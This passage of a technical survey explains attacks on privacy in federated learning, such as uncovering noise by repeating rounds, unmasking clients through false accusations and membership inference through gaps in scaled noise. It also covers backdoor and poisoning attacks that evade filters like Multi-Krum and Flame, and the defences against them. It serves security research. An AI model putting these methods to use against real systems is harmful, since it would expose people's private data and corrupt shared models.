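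Cancelling noise helps because a model is the running total of all its updates. If each round adds fresh noise, the noise in the model keeps growing, and after 100 rounds its standard deviation is ten times that of a single round's noise.

Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, explain the idea with a simple scheme. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the sums of the clients' updates and z₁, z₂ and so on are independent random values, the server receives

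g₁ + z₁ in the first round, and gₜ + zₜ − λzₜ₋₁ in every later round t.

λ is the fraction of the previous round's noise that the new round cancels, between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9, a tenth of each old noise value stays in the model. After 100 rounds, the total noise is z₁₀₀ + 0.1 · (z₁ + … + z₉₉), and its standard deviation is 1.4 times that of a single value, compared with ten times without cancellation.

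Because each later round contains part of the previous noise, the cancellation lets the server learn something about that noise and see the earlier updates more clearly. To keep the same μ, every noise value must be 1/√(1 − λ²) times as large, which is about 2.3 for λ = 0.9. The final noise is therefore about 3.2 times that of a single ordinary round. This is still less than a third of the noise in the ordinary method, assuming each client takes part only once.

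The original version of DP-FTRL arranges the noise in a binary tree instead. For eight rounds, the tree has a noise value for each round, each pair of rounds, each half and the whole. To release the total of the first seven rounds, the system adds the noisy sums for rounds 1–4, 5–6 and 7, so the total contains three noise values instead of seven.

Both schemes need someone to keep the noise after the round ends. Ordinary secure aggregation cannot do this, because the clients who added the noise may never return. *Secure Stateful Aggregation* (Ball, Bell-Clark and colleagues, 2024) points out that Google's deployment relies on a trusted server to supply the noise.

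In one proposal, the server stores the sums and the noise in encrypted form. Each group of clients holds shares of the key and passes the key on to the next group. The security proof assumes that only a limited fraction of any group is corrupt, and the proposal leaves protection against sybils (fake clients) to future work. If the server filled one group entirely with sybils, it would hold every share of the key and could decrypt the stored sums and noise.

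### Uncovering old noise by repeating a round

Takagi and Hasegawa's repeated-round attack can uncover stored noise that the server cannot read directly. They describe the attack on a system in which protected hardware adds the noise and saves its state after each round, so that training can continue after a crash. The server controls the saved copies and can restart the hardware from an old one.

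Suppose the hardware generates its noise from a fixed seed, so a repeated round has the same noise. The server first runs a round with the target and sybils that send zeros. If the target's update is 12 and the noise is 40, the result is 52. The server then restores the earlier state and repeats the round with only sybils, which gives 40. The difference is 12, the target's exact update, however large σ is.

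Fresh noise in every repetition prevents this subtraction but still exposes the noise from earlier rounds. Suppose the first round again gives 12 + 40 = 52, and λ is 0.9. The server then runs the second round many times with only sybils. Each run gives different new noise minus the same 36.

If the noise has a standard deviation of 40, the average of 100 repetitions is accurate to about 4. Dividing this average by −0.9 gives an estimate of the first round's noise that is accurate to about 4.4. The server subtracts this estimate from 52 and gets the target's update with a ninth of the intended noise. In effect, μ has become nine times as large, although the target took part only once and followed the protocol. If the noise were independent in every round, the server would learn nothing about an earlier round by repeating a later one.

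Hardware that never saves its state cannot restart from an old copy, but Takagi and Hasegawa show that the server can attack it another way. Training has to begin again after a crash, and the clients cannot tell a real crash from a fake one, so the server can announce a crash, start a new run with the honest clients and secretly finish the old run with sybils. The privacy guarantee must therefore count every interrupted run as complete. μ grows by a factor of 1.4 for a client that contributes to two runs and doubles for a client that contributes to four.

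Takagi and Hasegawa support these attacks with arguments, but their experiments measure the drawbacks of a defence. The arithmetic leaves little doubt that the attacks work if a server can repeat rounds and fill them with sybils. The attacks threaten systems that try to make DP-FTRL safe without a trusted server. In a system like Gboard's, where the server supplies the noise, a malicious server would not need to repeat rounds, because it could leave the noise out or subtract it.

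## Can flaws in masks and noise generation void a correct proof?

A proof of privacy assumes that an attacker cannot predict the masks and that the noise follows an exact formula. If a real system does not meet these assumptions, the proof is still correct but does not apply to it. An attacker may then be able to breach privacy without fake clients or altered models. Researchers have raised such problems with a protocol that reuses a secret mask, one that releases masks when the server accuses a client, and six systems that generate noise jointly, for which the evidence is strongest.

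### Reusing a secret mask

In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, clients must agree on new masks in every round because the server learns some of the old ones. *MicroSecAgg* (Guo, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2024) replaces these repeated agreements with a single setup. Each client draws a secret number r, gives shares of it to other clients and uses the same r in every round.

Zhang, Behnia and colleagues (2024) argue in *Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning* that this makes the masks predictable. Suppose a client's r is 57 in two rounds and its updates are 12 and 15. The masked updates are 69 and 72. An attacker who sees both can subtract them to get 3, the exact change in the update, without learning r. Zhang and colleagues point to earlier attacks that recover information about training data from such differences.

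MicroSecAgg's clients send masked values as exponents instead of sending 69 and 72 directly. In round k, the client sends H(k)⁶⁹, where H(k) is a public value that everyone computes from the round number. The protocol uses a mathematical group where computing a power is quick, but finding the exponent (the discrete logarithm) is impractical unless the exponent is small. The server multiplies all the messages, which adds their exponents, and uses the clients' shares to remove the sum of the r values. This leaves H(k) raised to the sum of the updates. In the basic version, that sum has at most about 20 bits, so the server can find it by searching. The same search would fail on a single masked update because it contains a random r from an enormous range.

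The attack that Zhang and colleagues describe has three steps:

1. The attacker intercepts a client's messages from two rounds.
2. It computes the discrete logarithm of each message and subtracts one from the other.
3. It uses the difference to infer training data.

They assume the attacker has enough computing power for the second step, and they report no experiment. Guo and colleagues' privacy proof relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which would be false if anyone could compute these logarithms. An attacker with that ability could probably also break the key agreement that protects the shares of r. It could then rebuild r and recover the whole update instead of the difference between two updates.

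An attack needing less computation would work if the protocol used the same base in every round. Dividing H⁷² by H⁶⁹ leaves H³, and a short search reveals the exponent 3. MicroSecAgg prevents this because the base H(k) changes every round and nobody knows how the bases are related. The reused secret is therefore a claimed flaw in MicroSecAgg, and nobody has demonstrated a break. The flaw would become real if a programmer kept the base fixed for convenience.

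To fix this, Zhang and colleagues propose that clients compute a new mask each round from the lasting secret and the round number. They suggest a key-homomorphic pseudorandom function, which lets the server remove the sum of many masks using only the sum of the secrets. MicroSecAgg's H(k)ʳ is already a standard example of such a function, so this repair might change little. Their other suggestion is to share a separate secret for every round and every weight during setup, but with 1,000 rounds and a million weights, each client would have to share a billion secrets.

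### Unmasking a client by accusing it

Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol is safe only if honest clients never release both a client's private mask and the masks it shares with others. ACORN-robust, a protocol from 2023, makes an exception for malicious clients so that a few of them cannot spoil a round. Each client must prove that its update is not too large and that it applied its masks correctly. If the masks don't match what the clients committed to, the server and clients exchange further messages to identify the malicious clients. The server then obtains both kinds of mask for each malicious client so that it can remove that client's contribution.

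Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Armadillo* that a malicious server could abuse this by accusing an honest client. In the earlier example, client 1 had the update 12, the shared masks 57 and 81, and the private mask 35, so it sent 85. After a false accusation, the server learns all three masks, subtracts them from 85 and wraps the result to get 12. If the clients add noise, only client 1's own small noise share still protects the update.

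ACORN-robust's designers acknowledge the problem. Their privacy proof assumes an honest-but-curious server, so the false accusation doesn't contradict it. But the accusation does show that a company can't add a procedure for removing cheaters to a protocol that protects against a malicious server and assume that the protection remains.

Ma and colleagues raise a similar concern about RoFL and ACORN-detect, two systems that check clients' updates. Both are said to protect privacy against a malicious server, but neither has a formal proof. The usual proof relies on an imaginary simulator that changes the output of a hash function after it is given the list of clients that stayed online. When clients must prove that they computed their masks correctly, they commit to that output in advance, so the simulator can't change it. The usual proof therefore doesn't work with ordinary commitments, but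 this does not show that the systems are insecure.

One solution is for the server to attach evidence of cheating to each accusation, which requires more communication. In Armadillo, each client sends encrypted shares of its key to a group of helper clients, which give the server only the sum of the keys, so the server never recovers a client's mask. A helper that receives a faulty share can complain, but it must prove the complaint by revealing how to decrypt that share.

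A client colluding with the server could exploit the helpers' complaints by copying an honest client's encrypted shares, submitting them as its own and waiting for the complaints to decrypt them. Ma and colleagues prevent this by tying each encrypted share to its sender, its recipient and the round's identifier. If a server restarted and reused an old identifier, another client in the same position could resubmit the old shares.

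Armadillo's proof also assumes an honest-but-curious server. A malicious server could forward an honest client's share to a helper with the wrong commitment. The helper would rightly complain, and its complaint would reveal the share.

### Why scaled noise has gaps

When every client adds its own noise share, colluding clients can subtract theirs. Some systems avoid this by generating the noise with secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate with numbers they have split into random-looking pieces. No party learns the noise, so none can subtract it. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy*, discovered that a common version of this method can destroy the privacy guarantee. They call it sample-and-scale:

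1. The parties draw a secret random number r from a standard Gaussian or Laplace distribution. (A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian.)
2. They multiply r by a public number s, which sets the amount of noise.
3. They add the result to the secret sum and publish the total.

With real numbers, s·r has exactly the right distribution. But these systems store numbers in fixed-point form, as multiples of a small step 2⁻ˡ, where l is the number of binary digits after the point. If r is R steps, then the noise is

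H = ⌊s·R⌋ steps,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. With s = 3, H can be 0, 3, 6 or any other multiple of 3, including negative ones, but nothing in between.

Suppose the true sum is 20 steps without the target's record and 21 steps with it.

| Target's record | True sum | Outputs that can occur |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 20 | …, 14, 17, 20, 23, 26, … |
| Present | 21 | …, 15, 18, 21, 24, 27, … |

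If the published total is 26, the noise was either 6 without the record or 5 with it. Since 5 is not a multiple of 3, the record was absent. The possible totals with and without the record don't overlap, so anyone who sees the total can always tell whether the record was there.

This is a complete failure of differential privacy. Let E be the set of outputs that can occur without the record. The output falls in E with probability 1 if the record is absent and with probability 0 if it is present. The definition then requires

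1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ,

which no ε can satisfy unless δ is 1.

The failure does not depend on the size of the record's contribution. With 20 binary digits after the point, one step is about a millionth. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 should hide a difference that small almost perfectly, yet the attacker can still identify the right sum with certainty. The gaps help the attacker unless the two sums differ by a multiple of 3 steps, in which case both sums allow the same outputs.

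With s = 4, every noise value is a multiple of 4 and ends in two zeros in binary, so adding it leaks the last two binary digits of the true sum by leaving them unchanged. Other values of s give less regular patterns. With s = 2.5, the possible non-negative noise values are 0, 2, 5, 7, 10, 12 and so on. For any s of at least 2, at least half of all values can never occur as noise.

### The guessing algorithm

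Fu and Wang used these gaps to build a membership inference attack. The attacker knows s, the number format and two candidate datasets, one with the target's record and one without. Differential privacy is supposed to hold against an attacker with this knowledge.

1. Convert the published total into a whole number of steps.
2. For each candidate, subtract its true sum from the total. The result H is the noise that this candidate would require.
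3. Check whether the noise could have been H. It could if some whole number R satisfies H/s ≤ R < (H + 1)/s.
4. If only one candidate passes, choose it.
5. If both pass, choose the candidate whose sum is closer to the published total.

In the example with s = 3, the candidate without the record requires H = 6. Its range, from 2 up to 2.33, contains the whole number 2, so it passes. The candidate with the record requires H = 5. Its range, from 1.67 up to, but not including, 2, contains no whole number, so it fails.

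The true candidate always passes because fixed-point addition is exact. The guess is therefore never worse than choosing the closer sum, which is the attacker's best strategy against correct noise. The attack doesn't require breaking any cryptography, and it would succeed even if r were a perfectly rounded sample.

Federated learning makes the attack easier because the server publishes many numbers at once, and a single impossible entry is enough to reject a candidate. If s = 3 and the differences between the two sums are unrelated to s, a wrong candidate has about a 1 in 3 chance of passing the check for one entry, and about a 1 in 14 million chance of passing for 15 independent entries.

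A developer who increases s to add noise and protect people better would make their records easier to detect. At s = 10, the noise can take only one value in ten, so a wrong candidate passes the check on any one entry about 10% of the time instead of 33%.

### Testing the attack on Orchard and DP-BREM+

Fu and Wang tested the algorithm on two published designs. Orchard, from 2020, computes private statistics on data from many users. DP-BREM+, from 2025, is a federated learning system whose clients jointly generate Gaussian noise. Fu and Wang compared their attack with a baseline that always chooses the closer candidate.

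| | Orchard | DP-BREM+ |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Sorting two-dimensional points into 3 clusters | Training a classifier for handwritten digits |
| Participants | 10,000 users | 100 clients |
| Noise | Laplace | Gaussian |
| Published numbers | 9 in each of 5 rounds | 26,010 in the tested round |
| Noise scale s | 1/ε for each published number | Clipping norm times σ |
| Success for s of at least 2 | Nearly 100% | 100% |

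In the Orchard test, the two candidate datasets differed by one randomly chosen user. Removing a user changed three numbers in each round, so the total privacy budget for the query was 15 times the ε for one number. At ε = 0.1 (s = 10), the total ε is 1.5. If both candidates are equally likely, no attacker should guess correctly more than 82% of the time, but this attack almost never failed. At this noise level, the numbers from a single round were enough to tell the datasets apart.

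DP-BREM+ adds noise to the momentum, a running combination of gradients from past rounds. As the noise grew, the baseline's success fell to 61%, while the attack's stayed above 87% and reached 100% whenever s was at least 2. DP-BREM+ states a privacy budget of ε ≈ 1, which would limit any attacker to about 73% success. That ε probably depends on keeping secret which randomly chosen 5% of the records each round uses, but the attacker in the test knew the batch. The baseline is therefore a fairer comparison than the stated ε.

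A developer of DP-BREM+ could trigger the flaw without changing the stated privacy budget. The budget depends on the noise multiplier σ, but s depends on both σ and the clipping norm. In the settings from the DP-BREM+ paper, larger clipping norms raise s from 1.5 to 3 and then to 7.5. The developer might choose a larger norm to distort the gradients less, and ε would remain at about 1.

The rounding method matters only when s is below 2. If the system always rounds down, the attack has an advantage over the baseline once s exceeds 1. Some systems round up or down at random, which fills in more of the missing values, and then the advantage begins at 2.

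Neither project's public code contained the noise sampler that its paper specified. Orchard's prototype added a single random bit instead of the noise, and the DP-BREM+ code drew ordinary Gaussian noise without any cryptography. Fu and Wang therefore built both samplers from the papers' descriptions, using Orchard's number format for both because DP-BREM+ does not specify one. Their results show that the published designs are unsafe, but not that anyone has attacked a working service. They list four other designs with the same weakness: Honeycrisp, PrivaDA, CaPS and a 2022 system for training models.

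The combined pipeline of Kairouz and colleagues does not have these gaps, because its clients draw whole-number noise that already has the right scale.

### Earlier attacks on floating-point noise

Similar problems occur in systems with a trusted server. Most software stores numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, so the spacing between representable numbers grows with their size. With three significant digits, for example, the next number after 1.23 is 1.24, but the next after 12.3 is 12.4. Fu and Wang trace attacks that exploit floating-point numbers to Mironov, who showed in 2012 that standard implementations of Laplace noise leak information through their least significant bits.

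Jin and colleagues extended floating-point attacks to Gaussian noise in 2022. Their attack needs two gradients that are far apart, so its success rate depended strongly on which records the attacker had to distinguish. It reached 92.6% when one record in a batch was replaced by one with a label that no other record in the batch had. When the replacement came from the same distribution as the original, success fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Fu and Wang's attack on fixed-point noise works with almost any difference between gradients. It reached 100% in both situations, and also when a record was removed rather than replaced.

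PrivaDA scales the noise in floating-point form and converts it to fixed-point form at the end. This leaves gaps whenever the noise itself is larger than 1, whatever the value of s. Fu and Wang put PrivaDA's sampler into the Orchard test and varied ε for each published number from 0.1 to 20. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time across this range. At ε = 0.1 it always succeeded, compared with 54.3% for the baseline. Its advantage disappeared above an ε of about 3, but only because there was so little noise that the baseline also reached 100%.

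Deployed software can have related problems. Fu and Wang cite a 2026 audit of Apple's differential privacy framework by Chourasia and colleagues, which found several vulnerabilities caused by how computers represent numbers.

### Three ways to close the gaps

The simplest repair is to round the true sum to the same coarse grid as the noise. With s = 3, the sums 20 and 21 both become 21, and every output is a multiple of 3 whichever dataset produced it. Rounding adds an error that grows with s. The error is a few millionths with 20 binary digits after the point, but with 8 digits and s = 10, the permitted values would be 0.04 apart.

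Another repair is to draw r with more binary digits, so that the scaled noise can reach every value. r needs at least log₂ s extra digits, rounded up, which is 2 for s = 3 and 4 for s = 10. The sum keeps its precision, but the parties must do the whole noise calculation with longer numbers.

Even after the gaps are filled, uneven probabilities can still leak information. With s = 3 and two extra digits, R counts quarter-steps and the noise is ⌊3R/4⌋. For R from 0 to 7, this gives 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. Every value occurs, but multiples of 3 are about twice as likely as their neighbours. An adaptive attacker could compare how likely each output is under the two candidates, and combining the small clues from 26,010 entries would make the attacker nearly certain which candidate is correct. Further digits would even out the probabilities.

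Fu and Wang consider neither repair provably secure, because both repairs assume that r is a perfectly rounded sample from the standard distribution. The parties would need to compute logarithms, square roots and cosines with exact rounding to produce such a sample, and Fu and Wang know of no multi-party protocol that does this.

Their preferred solution avoids both the scaling and these functions. The parties directly draw a whole number of steps, Z, with probability proportional to

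e^(−|z|/t), where t = s·2ˡ.

This is a Laplace distribution restricted to the fixed-point grid, and it gives every grid point the right probability. To draw from it, the parties first generate the size of the noise, G, one binary digit at a time. The probability of a given G is proportional to e^(−G/t). If the digits of G are G₀, G₁, G₂ and so on, then G = G₀ + 2G₁ + 4G₂ + …, and the probability splits into one factor for each digit. The digits are therefore independent coin tosses, and digit i is 1 with probability

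e^(−2ⁱ/t) / (1 + e^(−2ⁱ/t)).

For t = 3, the first three digits are 1 with probabilities of 42%, 34% and 21%. Two more secret coin tosses determine the sign and give zero its correct probability. The protocol must cut off extremely large values, which increases δ very slightly.

For Gaussian noise, the protocol draws candidates from the Laplace distribution and accepts each with a probability that makes the accepted values Gaussian. If it stopped at the first accepted candidate, its running time would vary and could reveal something about the noise. Jin and colleagues found such timing leaks in earlier samplers. Fu and Wang therefore always draw the same number of candidates and secretly select the first accepted one.

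A proof shows that the protocol is secure against honest-but-curious participants, even if all but one collude. In a federated learning test on handwritten digits, the classifier was as accurate as with noise from a trusted server. The protocol also ran much faster than sample-and-scale.

Fu and Wang checked the noise with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the overall shape of a sample with the intended distribution. Their sampler passed, but the flawed one would almost certainly have passed too, because such narrow gaps barely affect the overall shape. The difference showed up only when they plotted the probability of each value in a narrow range. At s = 10, the flawed sampler produced only every tenth value, while theirs produced them all.

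## Can malicious clients use the privacy defences as cover?

Malicious clients can use both privacy defences to hide poisoning, which means sending harmful updates. They may aim to ruin the model, plant a hidden fault in it or make it leak more about other clients' data.

Most defences against poisoning compare the clients' updates and discard the outliers. A common filter, Multi-Krum, measures the distance from each update to its nearest neighbours and keeps the updates with the smallest total distances. Secure aggregation makes this impossible because the server can access only the sum of the updates.

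Even when the server sees every update, noise makes comparing them much less informative. Suppose two updates of length 1 are identical, and each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of a million entries. The noise on each update then has a length of about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. Cosine similarity is 1 for updates in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Here it falls from 1 to about 1/(1 + 10²), or 0.01, so malicious clients that all push the model the same way no longer stand out.

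### Noise that cancels in the sum

*Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack called RING that exploits this effect. It plants a backdoor, which makes the model work normally except on inputs with a chosen trigger. In the image tests, the trigger was a white square near the top right corner, and the model assigned any image with the square to a class the attacker chose.

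RING assumes an honest-but-curious server that sees and filters every update. Honest clients protect their individual records by adding noise during training. The attacker controls at least two clients in the round and doesn't know which filter the server uses.

Each malicious client trains on poisoned data, clips its gradient and draws random noise. The malicious clients then average their noise values and each subtracts that average from its own. If three of them draw 5, −2 and 3, the average is 2, so they add 3, −4 and 1 instead. Each value looks like ordinary noise, but the three add up to zero, so they don't disturb the backdoor in the sum.

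Li and colleagues tested RING against six filters, using three image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and tweets. Six of the 30 clients in each round were malicious. With RING, the model misclassified an average of 90.3% of inputs containing the trigger, compared with 57.5% when malicious clients added noise as required and 51.9% when they added none.

The table shows the share of triggered MNIST images that the model misclassified at ε = 5. MESAS and Flame are two of the filters.

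| Malicious clients out of 30 | Required noise, no filter | No noise, no filter | RING, no filter | RING against MESAS | RING against Flame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 89% | 87% | 4% | 83% |
| 4 | 82% | 99.9% | 99% | 93% | 99.97% |
| 6 | 97% | 99.95% | 99.98% | 98% | 99.99% |

When there are only two malicious clients, their noise values are exact opposites, which MESAS can detect. With six, some filters were counterproductive. Multi-Krum, for example, kept 97% of the malicious updates but only 42% of the honest ones.

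Cancelling two clients' noise removes only a fifteenth of the noise variance in the sum, so it probably doesn't explain the whole jump from 41% to 87%. Clients that follow the rules also add noise while they train, which makes it harder for them to learn the backdoor.

RING evaded filters more easily when privacy was stronger. At ε = 10, where there is less noise, Multi-Krum, Flame and a third filter, FreqFed, limited its success rate on MNIST to 11–14%. At ε = 5, its success rate was nearly 100% against all three. The results on tweets are less informative because the models classified only 53–66% of ordinary tweets correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

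Li and colleagues did not use secure aggregation in their experiments, but they note that it would disable filters that inspect individual updates. The attackers would then not need to disguise their updates and could leave out their noise, as in the third column. Under distributed differential privacy, if six of 30 clients left out their noise shares, the honest clients' μ would also rise by about 12%.

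Adding more noise at the server was not a practical remedy. In one test, it cut the backdoor's success rate from 99.9% to 42%, but it also cut the model's accuracy from 88% to 11%.

### Ruining the model

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, studied attackers who want to make the model useless. They tested three training methods with local differential privacy on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. In the main tests, two of 20 clients were malicious. There was no secure aggregation, so the server saw every client's upload.

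The simplest attack trains the model in reverse, so that its errors grow. A stronger one chooses the result the attacker wants and works backwards. If n of N clients are malicious, each of them sends

(N · target − (N − n) · estimate) / n,

where "estimate" is the attacker's guess of what an honest client will send. Suppose honest clients send 0.5 for some weight and the attacker wants the average to be −0.5. With two malicious clients out of 20, each sends 10 × (−0.5) − 9 × 0.5 = −9.5. The total is 18 × 0.5 − 2 × 9.5 = −10, and the average is −0.5.

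With one of the methods on MNIST, attackers who trained in reverse raised the error rate from 5% to 85%, even though they clipped their gradients and added noise as required. The stronger attack raised it to 89%, about the same as random guessing. Clipping gave little protection because it limited each record's gradient but not the whole upload.

Multi-Krum easily removed such extreme uploads. On Fashion-MNIST with 15% malicious clients, the stronger attack left the error rate at about 22%, the same as without an attack. Wang and colleagues then designed an adaptive attack that intercepts the honest clients' uploads, finds their centre, and keeps the malicious uploads as close to it as the nearest honest upload. For two of the three training methods, this raised the error rate above 60% with 15% malicious clients and to nearly 80% with 20%. Under strong privacy (ε = 0.75), 5–10% malicious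 clients were enough for a highly effective attack.

Secure aggregation would stop this attacker from reading the honest uploads. But it would also stop the server from running Multi-Krum, so the attacker could return to the simpler formula.

### Poisoning the model to see other clients' data

A client can also use poisoning to attack privacy. In *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025), one malicious client among ten tries to reconstruct the others' training images. It gets the combined update by comparing one round's model with the next, then applies gradient inversion. It also sends harmful updates to slow training, because a poorly trained model usually produces gradients that reveal more about the data.

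Yue and colleagues tested this on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Updates that reversed the sign of the gradient were the most harmful, cutting accuracy on MNIST from 81% to 48%. They also generally gave the most accurate reconstructions.

Choosing the wrong defence helped the attacker, improving the reconstructed images by 10–15%. Krum, a stricter version of Multi-Krum, keeps only one update per round, so everyone who receives the model can work out that client's update from how the model changed. Local differential privacy also helped the attacker in roughly the first 20 rounds, when stronger noise led to better reconstructions. The noise slows the training but doesn't make a given update easier to read. Later, strong noise could make the reconstructions worse, as intended.

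These reconstructions were poor to begin with. Their typical error per pixel in the first round was 0.29 on MNIST and 0.33 on Fashion-MNIST. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, guessing the same average grey for every pixel would give errors of about 0.31 and 0.35. The published examples show some recognisable shapes, but the experiment doesn't show that a client can recover detailed images.

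Yue and colleagues did not test secure aggregation. They argue that it cannot stop a client that reads the published model. This is true of the basic attack, but secure aggregation would prevent the server from using Krum and thereby exposing a single client's update.

### How far do clipping and noise limit malicious clients?

Li and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which differential privacy made models more resistant to backdoors. This makes sense in theory because differential privacy limits how much one client can change the probability of any outcome, including a backdoor in the finished model.

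The limit weakens as more clients collude. If each client can contribute a vector of length c, k clients pushing in the same direction can contribute one of length kc, so μ becomes kμ. Suppose μ = 0.5 for one client over the whole training run, and the model would have a particular fault 1% of the time without the malicious clients. Dong and colleagues' curve then gives the highest probability of that fault that the malicious clients could cause.

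| Malicious clients | μ for the group | Highest possible probability of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 9.2% |
| 4 | 2 | 37% |
| 6 | 3 | 75% |

The guarantee is useful against one or two colluding clients here, but offers little assurance against six. With μ = 0.1, it would take ten clients to reach 9.2%. The guarantee depends on the number of malicious clients, not their share of the total, so a large system with a small μ can still be vulnerable if an attacker controls hundreds of clients.

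This argument requires client-level protection. Li and colleagues used record-level protection, as did Wang and colleagues in their gradient-based methods, but this offers little against a malicious client that can poison all of its records. The argument also relies only on noise that malicious clients cannot remove, and it requires someone to enforce the clipping. A server can clip each update again if it sees them individually, but secure aggregation prevents this.

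### Proving that a hidden update is short

Clients can instead prove that their hidden updates are within a length limit. Armadillo, the secure aggregation protocol of Ma and colleagues, uses the fact that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. To prove that an update x is no longer than B, the client finds four whole numbers that satisfy

B² = ‖x‖² + a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄².

Suppose B = 5, so B² = 25. The update (3, 1) has a squared length of 10, which leaves 15. Since 15 = 3² + 2² + 1² + 1², the client can complete the proof. The update (4, 4) has a squared length of 32, which leaves −7, and the client can't complete the proof because a sum of squares is never negative. The client sends cryptographic commitments, which fix the numbers without revealing them, and proves that the squared length and the four extra squares add up to B².

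The calculation wraps around at a large number, which a cheater could exploit. If it wrapped at 100, −7 would be the same as 93, which equals 9² + 2² + 2² + 2². So the client must also prove that all the numbers are too small for their squares to wrap. Armadillo limits the size of each entry in a similar way.

The server can remove clients whose proofs fail and still compute the sum. Armadillo needs three rounds of messages for this, while ACORN-robust typically needs 9 to 13. Ma and colleagues chose their settings for systems in which at most 5% of clients are malicious and at most 5% drop out.

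For an update with about 16,000 entries, the proofs take a client around 15 seconds on one thread of an Apple M4 processor. If the time grows in proportion, an update with a million entries would take about 15 minutes. Ma and colleagues designed the system for small models and consider large language models out of scope.

A length limit would stop the upload of −9.5 in the earlier example. If each malicious client could send nothing below −1, the two could lower the average only from 0.5 to 0.35. But any update within the limit still passes, including a reversed gradient or one that carries a backdoor. Malicious clients can also repeat a small harmful update in every round.

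Noise makes the limit harder to set. With 100 clients, σ = 1 and 16,000 entries, an honest client's noise share is about 13c long. A limit on the noisy update would have to be at least this large, and a malicious client could leave out the noise and use the whole limit for poisoning. To keep the limit at c, clients would have to prove that their updates were within it before noise was added, and separately prove that they generated the noise correctly. Armadillo's proofs don't cover how clients generate privacy noise.

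### Filtering updates with two servers

Splitting updates between two servers makes it possible to check them for harmful directions as well as excessive lengths. *DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) improves on an earlier system, LSFL. In LSFL, each client sends one server its update plus a random value and the other server its update minus the same value. Neither server can read the update alone, but the average of the two pieces is the update.

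In LSFL, one server sends the other the difference between half of each client's piece and the average update. If one client reveals its own piece to the receiving server, that server can work out the average and use it to recover every other client's piece and update.

DSFL avoids this by comparing groups. With ten clients, it forms six overlapping groups of three and one group of all ten. One server measures how far each group's average is from the overall average. A client's score is the sum of these distances for all the groups it belongs to, and the system keeps the clients whose scores are closest to the median.

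Herath and colleagues tested DSFL with up to 30% malicious clients, which mislabelled their data and reversed their updates. They report 97.15% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is surprisingly high, since the same type of network usually reaches about 95% when trained on all the data in one place. They did not describe attackers who adapt their updates to the group scores.

DSFL's privacy still depends on the two servers not colluding, because together they could recover every update. Two clients in a group of three can also collude with the server that calculates the averages to expose the third. Even without collusion, new groups in every round give that server more sums to combine, as in the attack of Lam and colleagues. The random values cancel, so DSFL provides no differential privacy.

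Two servers can also run an ordinary filter on hidden updates, but this is slow. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) report in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* that a private version of Flame took 14,840 seconds, about four hours, for one round with 32 clients. Their system, ABBR, compresses each update with a random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between updates, and runs the filter on the compressed versions. The communication needed to compare updates therefore no longer grows with the size of the model. However, ABBR uses existing filters, including Multi-Krum and Flame, and hiding the updates doesn't help these filters detect RING, which evaded both in most tests.

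## What does a proven privacy bound rule out, and what does a failed attack show?

A proven privacy bound covers every attack, including those nobody has invented yet, if the system meets the conditions of the proof. A failed attack shows only that one method did not work. But a bound with a large ε can be so loose that it rules out very little. People who defend a large ε often point to attacks that failed.

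### From ε to limits on an attacker

The definition of differential privacy leads directly to limits on membership inference. Let E be the set of outputs for which the attacker answers "present". The probability of E is the true positive rate if the target took part and the false positive rate if it did not, so

true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ.

The definition also applies to the outputs for which the attacker answers "absent". This limits the false negative rate, which is the share of present targets that the attacker misses:

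false negative rate ≥ e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − false positive rate).

*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) combines both limits into one curve. The table applies the limits at a false positive rate of 0.1% and δ = 10⁻⁵. Its last column gives the exact maximum for Gaussian noise with the same ε and δ.

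| ε | True positive rate is at most | False negative rate is at least | Best true positive rate against Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 99.7% | 0.24% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.03% | 7.7% |
| 50 | just below 100% | 2 × 10⁻²⁰% | 99.98% |

At ε = 8, e^ε is 2,981, so for a false positive rate of 0.1% the first formula allows a true positive rate of up to 298%, which rules out nothing. The formula stops ruling anything out at ε = 6.9 for that false positive rate, and at ε = 4.6 for a rate of 1%. The second formula always sets some limit, but at ε = 8 it guarantees only that the attacker misses at least one in about 3,000 of the clients that are present.

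An ε of 8 still restricts attackers who must keep false positives very rare. At a false positive rate of one in 100,000, the first formula limits the true positive rate to 3%.

For Gaussian noise, ε = 8 corresponds to a μ of about 1.7. At ε = 50, μ is about 6.7, and even the exact curve allows almost perfect detection.

### Why is reconstruction harder than membership inference?

A membership inference attacker only has to answer a yes-or-no question, while a reconstruction attacker has to find the right record among many possible ones. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) used this difference to derive a bound on reconstruction in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*. Their attacker knows every training record except the target and has some prior knowledge about the target. Let κ be the probability that the attacker's best possible guess, made before seeing the system's output,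 succeeds.

If the system had trained without the target, its output would contain nothing about the record, and the attacker would still succeed with probability κ at most. Including the target can multiply the probability of any outcome by no more than e^ε. For a system with δ = 0, the chance of reconstruction is therefore at most

κ · e^ε.

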